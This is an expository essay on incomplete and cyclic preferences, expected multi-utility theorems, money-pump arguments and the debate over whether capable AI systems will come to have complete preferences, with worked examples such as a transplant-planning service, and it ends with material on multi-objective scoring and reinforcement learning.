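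The two functions extend her preferences to new choices. A coin toss between cocoa and coffee has an expected utility of 0.2 under the first function and 0.35 under the second. A lottery with a 40% chance of tea has an expected utility of 0.4 under both, so she should prefer the lottery. If the chance of tea is 30%, the lottery's expected utility is higher than the coin toss's under the first function but lower under the second, so the theorem leaves the two unranked.

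The proof uses changes in probability. By independence, if moving some probability from coffee to cocoa improves one lottery, the same move improves every lottery in which it is possible, and so does a larger or smaller version of it. By transitivity, two successive improvements add up to an improvement. The improving changes therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The continuity condition makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary. A closed convex cone is exactly the region where a set of linear inequalities all hold, and each inequality requires that the expected value of some utility function not fall. If preferences are complete, one inequality is enough.

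The set of functions is not unique. According to Leonetti, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after constants are added. So one can multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add to the set any weighted average of its members without changing the preferences represented. In the example, her preferences fix the range of values for cocoa, from 0.4 to 0.7. Adding a third function that gives cocoa 0.5 would change nothing, because it is an average of the two she already has. If the added function gave cocoa 0.8 instead, her preferences would change, since she could no longer rank cocoa against a lottery with a 75% chance of tea.

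This uniqueness depends on lotteries. Without them, the five yes-or-no functions and the two marks represent the same order of plans, although one set is not made of averages of the other.

The set of utility functions can be difficult to work with. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that it may have to be infinite even with finitely many outcomes. Finding the maximal lotteries is then like finding the Pareto-optimal policies for a society with infinitely many members.

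### Pareto dominance and admissible weights

The uniqueness result also explains how Pareto dominance relates to weighted scores. Give lives a weight w and fairness a weight 1 − w, so that a plan's score is

w × lives + (1 − w) × fairness.

One plan is at least as good as another by dominance exactly when its score is at least as high for every w from 0 to 1. At the two extremes of w, the score is just the fairness mark or just the lives mark, and in between it is a weighted average of the two. Using dominance therefore means treating every weighting as admissible, including one that ignores lives.

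Few people have a target that permissive. Dominance could not rank Wang's two options, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because it allows a weighting that counts only the pleasure of eating the cake. Anyone who rules out that weighting, and others close to it, can easily rank the two.

Suppose the transplant service decides that the weight w on lives must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. One life is then worth between 3/7 and 7/3 of a fairness mark. The difference between two plans' scores changes linearly with w, so a plan that scores at least as well as another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also does so at every weight in between.

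| Plan | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| P+ | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Q | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| R | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The number of ranked pairs rises from two to five. P+ is still better than P, and Q is still better than D, but now P, P+ and R are also better than D. The other five pairs are incomparable: Q against each of P, P+ and R, and R against P and P+. P+, Q and R are still the maximal plans. If the service narrowed the range to between 0.35 and 0.65, P+ would also beat Q, with 4.15 against 4 at the lower end, and Q would no longer be maximal.

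If the service settled on a weight of exactly 0.5, P and R would both score 5 and be equally good, but dominance alone does not rank them.

A service that could not name one exact weight must still name two exact limits for the range, although the limits' exact values matter only for pairs whose scores tie at or near one of them. P beats D only because the two tie at 0.3 and P is ahead everywhere else in the range. If the range began at 0.29, P would score 2.9 there against D's 3, and the pair would be incomparable.

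Under the rule of Dubra and colleagues, P is better than D despite their tie at 0.3 under one admissible score. Evren studies representations in which every function must respect every strict preference, so a tie under any function would rule out a strict preference. Maximising any one of these functions then always leads to a maximal lottery. But such preferences violate the continuity condition of Dubra and colleagues unless they have no gaps or no strict preferences.

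According to Wang, the planning software in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and engineers already look for ranges of weights that keep the car reliable in different driving conditions. The software still runs with one weighting at a time, so it ranks every pair of trajectories. Wang also says that nobody claims the chosen weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

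### Where real numbers run out

A set of expected utilities cannot represent absolute priorities any more than a single one can. Suppose the service always puts expected lives first and uses fairness only to break ties. A lottery that gives a small chance of a plan saving 11 lives, and otherwise gives P, saves more than 10 lives on average, however small the chance. It is therefore better than P+, so every function in the set must give it at least as high an expected utility as P+. As the chance shrinks towards zero, the lottery's expected utility approaches that of P, so every function must also put P at least as high as P+. But P+ is better than P, so no set can represent these preferences.

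The same holds for an AI system that puts obeying a shutdown instruction above any chance of any other gain. A pair of numbers can still represent this priority if the second number counts only when the first numbers are equal. This rule differs from unanimity.

McCarthy and colleagues' continuity axiom, mixture continuity, rules out these priorities. It says that if every mixture of X and Y with some chance of X is better than Z, then Y is at least as good as Z. The proof above shows that preferences must satisfy this axiom to be represented by a set of real-valued expected utilities. The axiom is also sufficient when the lotteries vary in countably many independent directions, as they do when there are countably many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues were surprised to find that in every larger space, some preferences satisfy independence and mixture continuity but have no such representation.

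McCarthy and colleagues restore the result with another axiom, countable domination. It requires that there be a countable list of comparisons such that every difference in value is no larger than a finite multiple of some difference on the list.

Leonetti found a similar limit while studying a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. He considered lotteries with finitely many possible results, drawn from a set of outcomes of any size, and used a stronger continuity condition than mixture continuity. The representation theorem then holds exactly when the set of outcomes is finite or countable. This is consistent with the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which uses an even stronger continuity condition that takes account of how close outcomes are to one another. The failure for uncountable sets doesn't affect a service choosing among five plans or a model comparing texts of finite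 length, since each has at most countably many outcomes.

### Cycles and a number for each pair

A multi-utility representation cannot contain a cycle, because if every function ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then every function ranks A at least as high as C. To allow cycles, Fishburn assigned numbers to pairs of options instead of single options. In his representation, φ(A, B) is the strength of the preference for A over B. It is positive if A is preferred, negative if B is preferred, and zero if neither is. The function φ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the options changes only the sign, so φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B).

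The buyer of Christmas ornaments preferred box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. If her three preferences are equally strong, they look like this:

| Row against column | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Box 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A lottery P is preferred to a lottery Q if the average of φ(A, B) is positive when box A is drawn from P and box B is drawn independently from Q. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(A, B) = u(A) − u(B), which makes the values of φ around any cycle of options add up to zero. Here φ(1, 2) + φ(2, 3) + φ(3, 1) = 3, so no utility function could have produced these values.

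Every box loses to another box, but a lottery with a one-third chance of each box loses to nothing. Against box 1, for example, it has equal chances of a tie, −1 and 1, which average zero. If the preferences differ in strength, the chances change. With φ(1, 2) = 1, φ(2, 3) = 2 and φ(3, 1) = 3, the unbeaten lottery gives boxes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6.

*Multicriteria Efficiency with Arbitrary Finite Sets and Cyclic Preferences* (1988) proves a more general result for options judged on several criteria. If there are finitely many options and Fishburn's method extends the preferences on each criterion to lotteries, some lottery is undominated, even when the original preferences are cyclic.

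This method gives up independence as well as transitivity. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2, so independence would require her to prefer an even chance of box 1 or box 3 to an even chance of box 2 or box 3. Averaging Fishburn's numbers over the four possible pairs gives (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −1/4, so she prefers the second gamble instead. The numbers also cannot distinguish equality from incomparability, because both give zero.

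Leonetti uses a family of sets of utility functions to represent preferences that satisfy independence but can be cyclic, incomplete, or both. One lottery is at least as good as another when every set in the family contains at least one function that gives the first lottery at least as high a value as the second.

Majority voting is an example. Suppose three voters rank three options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and let the family consist of the three possible pairs of voters. Option 1 is at least as good as option 2, because the first and third voters rank it higher and every pair includes at least one of them. Option 2 is not at least as good as option 1, because neither voter in the pair of those two favours it. The same reasoning puts option 2 above option 3 and option 3 above option 1, which completes the cycle. If each set in the family held only one voter, the rule would require unanimity,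 which is a multi-utility representation again.

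## Does rationality require complete and transitive preferences?

The main argument for complete and transitive preferences is the money pump, in which an agent makes a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and ends up certainly worse off. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rational people must have complete and transitive preferences. Some people in AI safety use them to predict that capable AI systems will develop such preferences. An argument can support one of these claims without supporting the other.

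### A pump for cycles

The buyer of Christmas ornaments prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose she owns box 1 and a seller owns the other two.

1. The seller offers her box 3 for box 1. She prefers box 3, so she accepts.
2. The seller offers her box 2 for box 3. She prefers box 2, so she accepts.
3. The seller offers to return box 1 for box 2 and a penny. She prefers box 1 by enough to pay a penny, so she accepts.

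She has box 1 again but is a penny poorer, and the seller can start over. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap among three contracts. After three swaps the professor has the original contract back and has lost $60.

The payment assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a tiny amount to get it. The pump also assumes that the buyer treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last offer, so taking box 2 would leave her with box 1 and a penny less. She would rather have box 3, so she stops there and loses nothing.

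If she does not know what is coming, her loss may be due to ignorance and not to her preferences. Gustafsson therefore lets the agent know everything in advance and reorders the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The buyer owns box 1, and the seller leaves as soon as she accepts one of these offers:

1. Pay a penny and keep box 1.
2. Swap box 1 for box 2.
3. Swap box 1 for box 3.

If she refused all three offers, she would keep box 1 for nothing, but she would accept the third because she prefers box 3 to box 1. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her box 3. She prefers box 2 to box 3, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her box 2. She would rather have box 1 and a penny less than box 2, so she accepts the first offer and pays the penny. A longer series of offers can make her pay over a million dollars.

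Some other pumps assume that the agent would still trust its future self to be rational after making an irrational choice. This one does not, because the choice it leads to comes first and ends the dealings. It does need three further assumptions:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If preferences would force an agent to do this in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a seller.
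- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that are still open, and not on any that the agent has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.

One can resist the argument by describing the options more finely. Someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home is cowardly only when done to avoid a mountain. Staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home for other reasons are different outcomes, so there is no cycle. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only when a rational person may care about the difference, since otherwise the distinctions could excuse any behaviour. His argument therefore relies on a judgement about what rational people may care about.

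The buyer could also plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. But then she would have to refuse box 3 at the end, although she prefers it to box 1 and has nothing else to gain by refusing. She can keep her penny only by acting against one of her own preferences, which is a strong reason to think something is wrong with her preferences.

Transitivity rules out more than cycles. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so one lump is as good to him as two, and two are as good as three. But he can tell three from one and prefers three. His preferences are therefore not transitive, even though his strict preferences form no cycle. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for such cases, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

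### A pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the transplant service ranks its plans by Pareto dominance and currently holds P+, which scores 10 for lives and 1 for fairness.

1. It swaps P+ for Q, which scores 4 and 4. The two are incomparable, so the service may take either.
2. It swaps Q for P, which scores 10 and 0. These two are also incomparable, so again it may take either.

The service ends up with P, which saves as many lives as P+ but is less fair. Swapping P+ for Q requires only that an agent may choose either of two incomparable options. Swapping Q for P requires that it may do so whatever it did before, even if it has just given up something better than P. This second requirement is Decision-Tree Separability again, and most of the dispute is about it.

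This pump is weaker than the one for cycles because the service can refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. If it stops at Q, the trader has gained nothing for certain. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, but he uses it to argue for a stricter rule of choice:

1. The two swaps together are irrational, because the service ends with P when it could have kept P+.
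2. If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Swapping Q for P is not irrational, because P+ is no longer available and the service does not prefer Q to P.
4. So swapping P+ for Q is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. So swapping P+ for Q is irrational even if the service would have stopped at Q.

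On this view, a rational agent rejects a course of action that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. The service would then keep P+ and escape the simple pump, but a cleverer trader can exploit this caution.

Let P− be a plan that scores 9 for lives and 0 for fairness, so it is slightly worse than P but still incomparable with Q. The service holds P+, and the trader makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the service accepts one.

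| Offer | If the service accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P− or Q | Accepts |
| 2 | P− | Q | Either |
| 3 | Q | P+ or D | Accepts |
| 4 | D | P+ | Either |

The reasoning again runs backwards. D and P+ are incomparable, so the service might take either at the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to D, which is worse than Q, but to nothing better than Q, so a cautious service accepts Q. At the second offer it then chooses between P− and Q, which are incomparable, so it might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to P−, which is worse than P, but to nothing better than P. So the service gives up P+ for P, although it could have kept P+ by refusing every offer.

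This is Gustafsson's main argument that rationality requires complete preferences. He also replies to Aumann's complaint that completeness would make people rank situations they will never face. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and a person with complete preferences likewise needs only a way to reach a ranking when she compares two options. This answers the worry about storage, but someone like Sartre's student might compare his options carefully and still not reach a ranking.

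### A policy that blocks the pump

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a simple policy for agents with incomplete preferences, under which they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. If the service has swapped P+ for Q, it refuses P, because P is worse than P+.

The policy also works against the four offers. A service that follows it will not accept P− after refusing P, or D after refusing Q. Refusing P, the first offer, can therefore lead only to Q or P+. Neither is worse than P, and P+ is better, so a cautious service now refuses P.

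Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. It does this only if at least one of them is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules out Y and leaves Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X.

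The buyer with cyclic preferences cannot escape in the same way, because her plan requires her to refuse a box she prefers, whereas the service's plan only settles choices that its preferences leave open.

Gustafsson would object that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability. Once the service holds Q, P+ is no longer available, and he compares caring about it to caring about a sunk cost. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this principle as the critical assumption behind money pumps. The principle does not require forgetting, though, since an agent could remember P+ and still think it irrelevant. The comparison with sunk costs is weak because someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket gives up an evening she would prefer, whereas the service gives up nothing it prefers to Q by refusing P. Its preferences do not settle the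 choice between P and Q, so something else has to, and its history seems as good a basis as any.

This reply does not refute Gustafsson. If Separability is true, taking P after giving up P+ is not irrational, and his argument succeeds. But anyone who finds incomplete preferences reasonable can reject Separability instead and lose little by doing so.

### Predictions about AI systems

Thornley mainly targets the prediction about AI. The argument for it starts from a supposed coherence theorem, according to which any agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

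According to Thornley, nobody has proved such a theorem. The representation theorems are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people can accept bets that guarantee a loss if their degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but this restricts their beliefs, not their preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

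A commenter objected that Thornley's title is wrong, because these are real theorems about coherence in a looser sense, and that few of the people he quotes believe anything so strong. What to call the theorems is a question about words, and the objection doesn't refute Thornley's point that none of them proves the first step of the argument. The commenter also challenged him to describe a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences, which is a fairer test of the prediction.

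Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, so it does not fill the gap. To predict how AI systems will behave, one would have to replace Separability with the claim that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. That claim is false of any system that follows Thornley's policy, whether or not the policy is rational.

The two claims also differ in how much the rarity of money pumps matters. If Gustafsson's assumptions are right, a pump that no one will ever meet can still show that preferences are irrational. But it will not change an AI system. For the system to change, it would have to suffer losses or expect to, and its training or its own decisions would have to respond by filling the gaps in its preferences. However, the existence of a safe policy does not show that any system will learn it.

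### Proofs for a more general rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) developed a formal rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it, and follows any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier step. A service that has moved from P+ to Q will not go on to P, because a plan ending in P was always worse than one ending in P+.

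Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. When there is no uncertainty, the agent only needs to look ahead at each step and start on a plan that the rule allows. The result also holds when chance plays a part, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent reasons backwards from the end, the result holds without that restriction. However, backward reasoning with a similar rule that ignores earlier steps does not always prevent losses.

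The proofs need only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity. It forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The condition rules out the preferences of the ornament buyer and the coffee drinker, but it allows A to be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, while A and C remain incomparable. Preferences satisfy it exactly when filling in their gaps could make them complete and transitive. So an agent can avoid sure losses without filling in the gaps, as long as they could be filled in this way.

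### Does the policy complete the preferences?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, suspects that the rule still effectively completes the agent's preferences. In a comment on Petersen's article, he argues that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. A service that gives up P+ for Q and then refuses P does look as if it prefers Q to P.

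Petersen replies that this confuses what an agent chooses with what it has to choose. A mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water may set off towards the hay. Anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have set off towards the water.

A complete ranking can always be found that fits the single path the service actually takes, but no complete ranking fits everything it might do in separate situations. If it can have P+ or Q, it might take Q. If it can have only Q or P, and has never turned down P+, it might take P. If a complete ranking lay behind both choices, Q would be at least as good as P+ and P at least as good as Q, so P would be at least as good as P+, which is false.

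Unforeseen choices are harder to handle. Suppose the service gives up P+ for Q and only then learns that it could have P. To avoid a loss, it has to refuse P and so temporarily treat Q as better than P. Petersen proves that this never happens if the unforeseen choices involve only options the agent already knew about.

If new options can appear, he limits how far the process can go by assuming that the options fall into classes, with two options comparable exactly when they are in the same class. At least one option from each class then stays open, however many choices the agent faces. Under dominance, the five transplant plans fall into three classes: P+ with P, Q with D, and R alone. The service would therefore always be free to choose among P+, Q and R.

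But few partial orders divide into such classes. A sixth plan that scored 11 for lives and 5 for fairness would beat both P+ and Q. It would have to be in the same class as each of them, but they are incomparable with each other, so the proof would no longer apply.

### The gains from commitment

Wentworth and David Lorell have also argued that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them, and Petersen wrote his article partly in reply. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, they share a pizza and change its topping only if both prefer the new one. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either.

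Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, which Wentworth vetoes. In the other, they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni, which Lorell vetoes. If they agree in advance to drop both vetoes, their chances change as follows:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Without vetoes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

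The chance of anchovy stays the same, and pepperoni, which they both prefer, replaces mushroom. They now act as if they had a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If the situations are not equally likely, they can randomise. For example, if the offer of pepperoni is twice as likely as the offer of anchovy, Lorell can drop his veto half of the time, and the chance of anchovy again stays the same.

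Wentworth and Lorell think the argument applies whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both, as in the small improvement test. They present it as a sketch, and it requires both kinds of offer to have some chance of occurring. The two parties must agree on how likely the offers are and be able to commit to an agreement. They must also be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make the agreement.

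That last condition is the weakest. Trading only for something strictly better is a poor policy. Thornley points out that it protects an agent from trading P+ for Q and then Q for P, but also stops it from trading P for Q and then Q for P+. An agent that looks ahead can make both of the swaps needed to reach P+ without changing its preferences. If a short-sighted agent never learns what it missed, the loss gives it no reason to change.

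Wentworth answers that an agent can be far-sighted without knowing which offers will come. It can then plan for each possible offer, and a good plan for the pizza example would accept both trades. This plan recovers the gain but has the same effect as dropping the vetoes.

The similarity has a mathematical explanation. If the pair can randomise among plans, the expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Any plan that no other plan beats for both then maximises some weighted average of their utilities. An agent that chose such a plan for its whole life in advance would therefore behave as if it maximised a single score. But its preferences would not determine the weights, and it could have chosen others. Wentworth is therefore right about the behaviour that results from such a plan, though the agent did not have to choose that plan, as Petersen argues.

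For predictions about AI, it also matters who makes the commitment. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might make it for a short-sighted system. The system's preferences could then become complete without the system deciding anything, but whether they do depends on the offers it meets in training and on what its designers reward.

### Gambles between incomparable options

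Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when the results of a choice are uncertain. Suppose the service can choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | P | Q |
| Sweetened gamble | Q | P+ |

Both gambles give an even chance of Q. Otherwise the plain gamble gives P and the sweetened gamble gives P+, which is better. This seems a good reason to prefer the sweetened gamble. Yet if the service chooses the sweetened gamble, it gets Q instead of P if the coin lands heads, and P+ instead of Q if it lands tails. In either case, the service has no preference between the two outcomes. Caspar Hare developed this puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, in 2010.

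Two principles conflict. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, so it favours the sweetened gamble. Statewise Maximality allows an agent to have no preference against a gamble whose result is certain not to be worse than the alternative's, so it allows the plain one. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) keeps Stochastic Dominance and rejects Statewise Maximality. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) defends a criterion called Competitiveness, which agrees with Statewise Maximality instead.

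The pizza agreement has the same structure. In each situation, dropping the veto gives the pair a topping they do not prefer, but it improves their overall chances. Anyone who rejects Stochastic Dominance can therefore reject the case for the agreement. But rejecting Stochastic Dominance has a practical disadvantage, because a training process that rewarded average results would favour the sweetened gamble. Over a hundred independent tosses, the sweetened gamble would give about fifty results of Q and fifty of P+, while the plain gamble would give about fifty of P and fifty of Q.

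Some conflicts remain even if we accept Stochastic Dominance. A coin toss between P+ and R gives 5 for lives and 5.5 for fairness on average, while Q gives 4 for each with certainty. But the service will end up with either P+ or R, and it prefers neither to Q. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes Negative Dominance, which forbids preferring the toss. Under this principle, an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

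Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose the shopper who has no exchange rate between apples and oranges values gambles involving only one kind of fruit by their average.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to her as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a gamble with equal chances of these four results is also as good as no change.
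3. Improve two of the results. If she loses four apples, she now also gains four oranges, and if she loses four oranges, she now also gains four apples. By independence, the new gamble is better than no change.
4. In two of its four results she gains four oranges, and she either loses four apples or keeps them all. Together these are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. In the same way, the other two are as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
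5. By independence, a coin toss between these two trades is better than no change. But she prefers neither trade to no change, so Negative Dominance forbids this preference.

Lederman shows that the result still holds if she accepts trades at some exchange rates, as long as there are large enough gaps both when she gives up apples for oranges and when she gives up oranges for apples.

One of the three ways out is to give up Negative Dominance, as the expected multi-utility theory of Dubra and colleagues does. That theory keeps independence, so it ranks the toss between P+ and R above Q. Another is to give up independence in general, as Lederman does in a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance. His theory values a gamble by its average only when all its possible outcomes are comparable with one another. He proves that the theory is consistent, but it strangely implies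 that a gamble on apples and a gamble on oranges can each be as good as no change, while an even chance of getting one gamble or the other is not.

The third way out is to give up incomplete preferences. Negative Dominance is uncontroversial when preferences are complete, because an agent that does not prefer any outcome of one gamble to any outcome of another must find every outcome of the first equal to or worse than every outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

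Giving up Negative Dominance seems the least objectionable of the three. If the service takes the toss, it will end up with P+ or R, and neither is worse than Q. If it faces the same choice many times, tossing will on average save more lives and be fairer. Agents that violate independence, by contrast, may want to abandon a plan halfway through a gamble. Gustafsson has a money pump argument against them too, but as Thornley notes, the argument assumes that their preferences are complete.

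## What maximising a single score does to a partial order

No utility function can represent a target with incomparable options, but a score can still be useful. Someone who wants to avoid a mistake only needs the top-scoring option to be maximal, meaning that no available option is better. This is guaranteed if and only if, whenever one option is better than another, it also scores higher.

### When the top score is safe

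Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, prove that the top-scoring options are maximal in every set of options exactly when the score is a strict monotone, which gives the better of two options a higher number. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose the score is a strict monotone and X has the highest score in some set. Any better option in the set would have a higher score than X, which is impossible. So X is maximal.
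2. Now suppose the top-scoring options are maximal in every set, and let Y be better than X. In the set that contains only X and Y, X is not maximal, so it cannot have the top score. Y must therefore score higher than X.

The second half can also be used to test a score. If the score fails to rank Y above X for even one pair in which Y is better, maximising it can lead to choosing X when only those two are available.

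Strict monotones are often easy to find. If a finite list of functions represents the target, the sum of those functions is a strict monotone, because a better option is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. But some orders have no strict monotone, and Hack and colleagues mention certain rankings of infinite sequences of welfare levels, such as one level for each future generation. A ranking of these sequences has no strict monotone if swapping two generations' levels leaves a sequence equally good and raising some levels without lowering any makes it better. Any score for such a ranking will therefore sometimes fail to give the better of two sequences the higher value.

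### Entropy as a safe score

Shannon entropy does not represent majorization, the order the casino owner uses to compare games, but it is a strict monotone. One can turn any game into a better one for the owner by moving probability from likelier outcomes to less likely ones, which evens out the chances and raises the entropy.

Suppose a regulator allows only three-outcome games in which the first outcome is exactly 25 percentage points more likely than the second. The table compares the highest-entropy permitted game with another that Hack and colleagues use as an example.

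| | Highest entropy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of the three outcomes | 46.6%, 21.6%, 31.8% | 45%, 20%, 35% |
| Best chance betting on one outcome | 46.6% | 45% |
| Best chance betting on two outcomes | 78.4% | 80% |
| Entropy in bits | 1.517 | 1.513 |

Both games are maximal, as is every other permitted game in which the first outcome has a chance between 41.7% and 50%. An owner who maximises entropy makes no mistake, but she will never find the alternative, which she might want if most of her customers bet on one outcome.

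A different strict monotone would lead her to it. Any maximal option X can be given the top score by starting with a strict monotone whose values all lie between 0 and 1, then adding 1 to the scores of X and every option at least as good as X. The result is still a strict monotone, because whenever an option's score is raised, so is the score of everything better than it. Since X is maximal, only X and its equals get the extra 1, so they score highest. Choosing among maximal options can therefore be replaced by choosing among scores, as Hack and colleagues point out, but the target doesn't determine either choice.

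### Options that no weighted sum can reach

If the transplant service ranks its five plans by dominance, several scores are available to it:

| Plan | Lives | Fairness | Sum | Product | Smaller mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| P+ | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The sum ranks P+ highest, and P+ is maximal. Counting only lives fails the two-option test because P and P+ tie at 10. Any weighted sum passes if both weights are positive.

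Q is maximal too, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If lives have weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, P+ scores 1 + 9w, R scores 10 − 10w and Q always scores 4. As w rises, the score of P+ rises and that of R falls, and the two are equal at w = 9/19, where both are about 5.26. At every other weight one of them is higher than that, so the higher of the two is always above Q's 4.

The reason is visible on a graph with lives on one axis and fairness on the other, where all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum pushes this line outwards until it reaches the last plan. Q lies in a dent between P+ and R, so the line passes Q before then. Multiplying the objectives instead of adding them gives curved lines, which can reach some options in dents. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) multiplies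 its objectives for this reason, although some options remain out of reach. In the table, Q has the highest product.

An option can lose at every weighting even when its score is close to the highest. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options, including one with marks of (0.65, 0.3) that no other option dominates. With equal weights it scores 0.475, while the options with marks of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both score 0.5. At every other weighting, at least one of those two also beats it.

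Sometimes the unreachable option is the one people want. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, use a small test problem called Space Traders, in which a ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg it can take an indirect route, which is slow but safe, fly directly, or teleport, which takes no time but fails 15% of the time. Of the nine possible plans, five are undominated:

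| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct | Teleport | 76.5% | 5.5 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 72.25% | 0 |

The goal is the fastest plan with at least an 88% chance of success, which is to fly out directly and return indirectly. No weighted sum of success and time puts this plan first, because ranking it above two of the alternatives requires incompatible weights. It is 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than teleporting out but takes 6 units longer, so it ranks higher only if each point is worth more than 1.2 units of time. It is 7.5 units faster than taking the indirect route both ways but 10 points less likely to succeed, so it ranks higher only if each point is worth less than 0.75 units.

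### Allowing random choices

The coin toss between P+ and R has expected marks of 5 and 5.5, which beat Q's 4 and 4. If the service may choose at random and judges lotteries by their expected marks, Q is no longer maximal, and excluding it with the weighted sums was correct. The same is true in Space Traders, where a ship that takes the indirect route both ways a third of the time, and otherwise teleports out and returns indirectly, succeeds 90% of the time and takes 13 units on average instead of 14.5.

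This holds much more generally. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and its policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a random one may choose its action by chance. With several objectives, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it on expected results. Qiu and colleagues show that weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if they must be deterministic.

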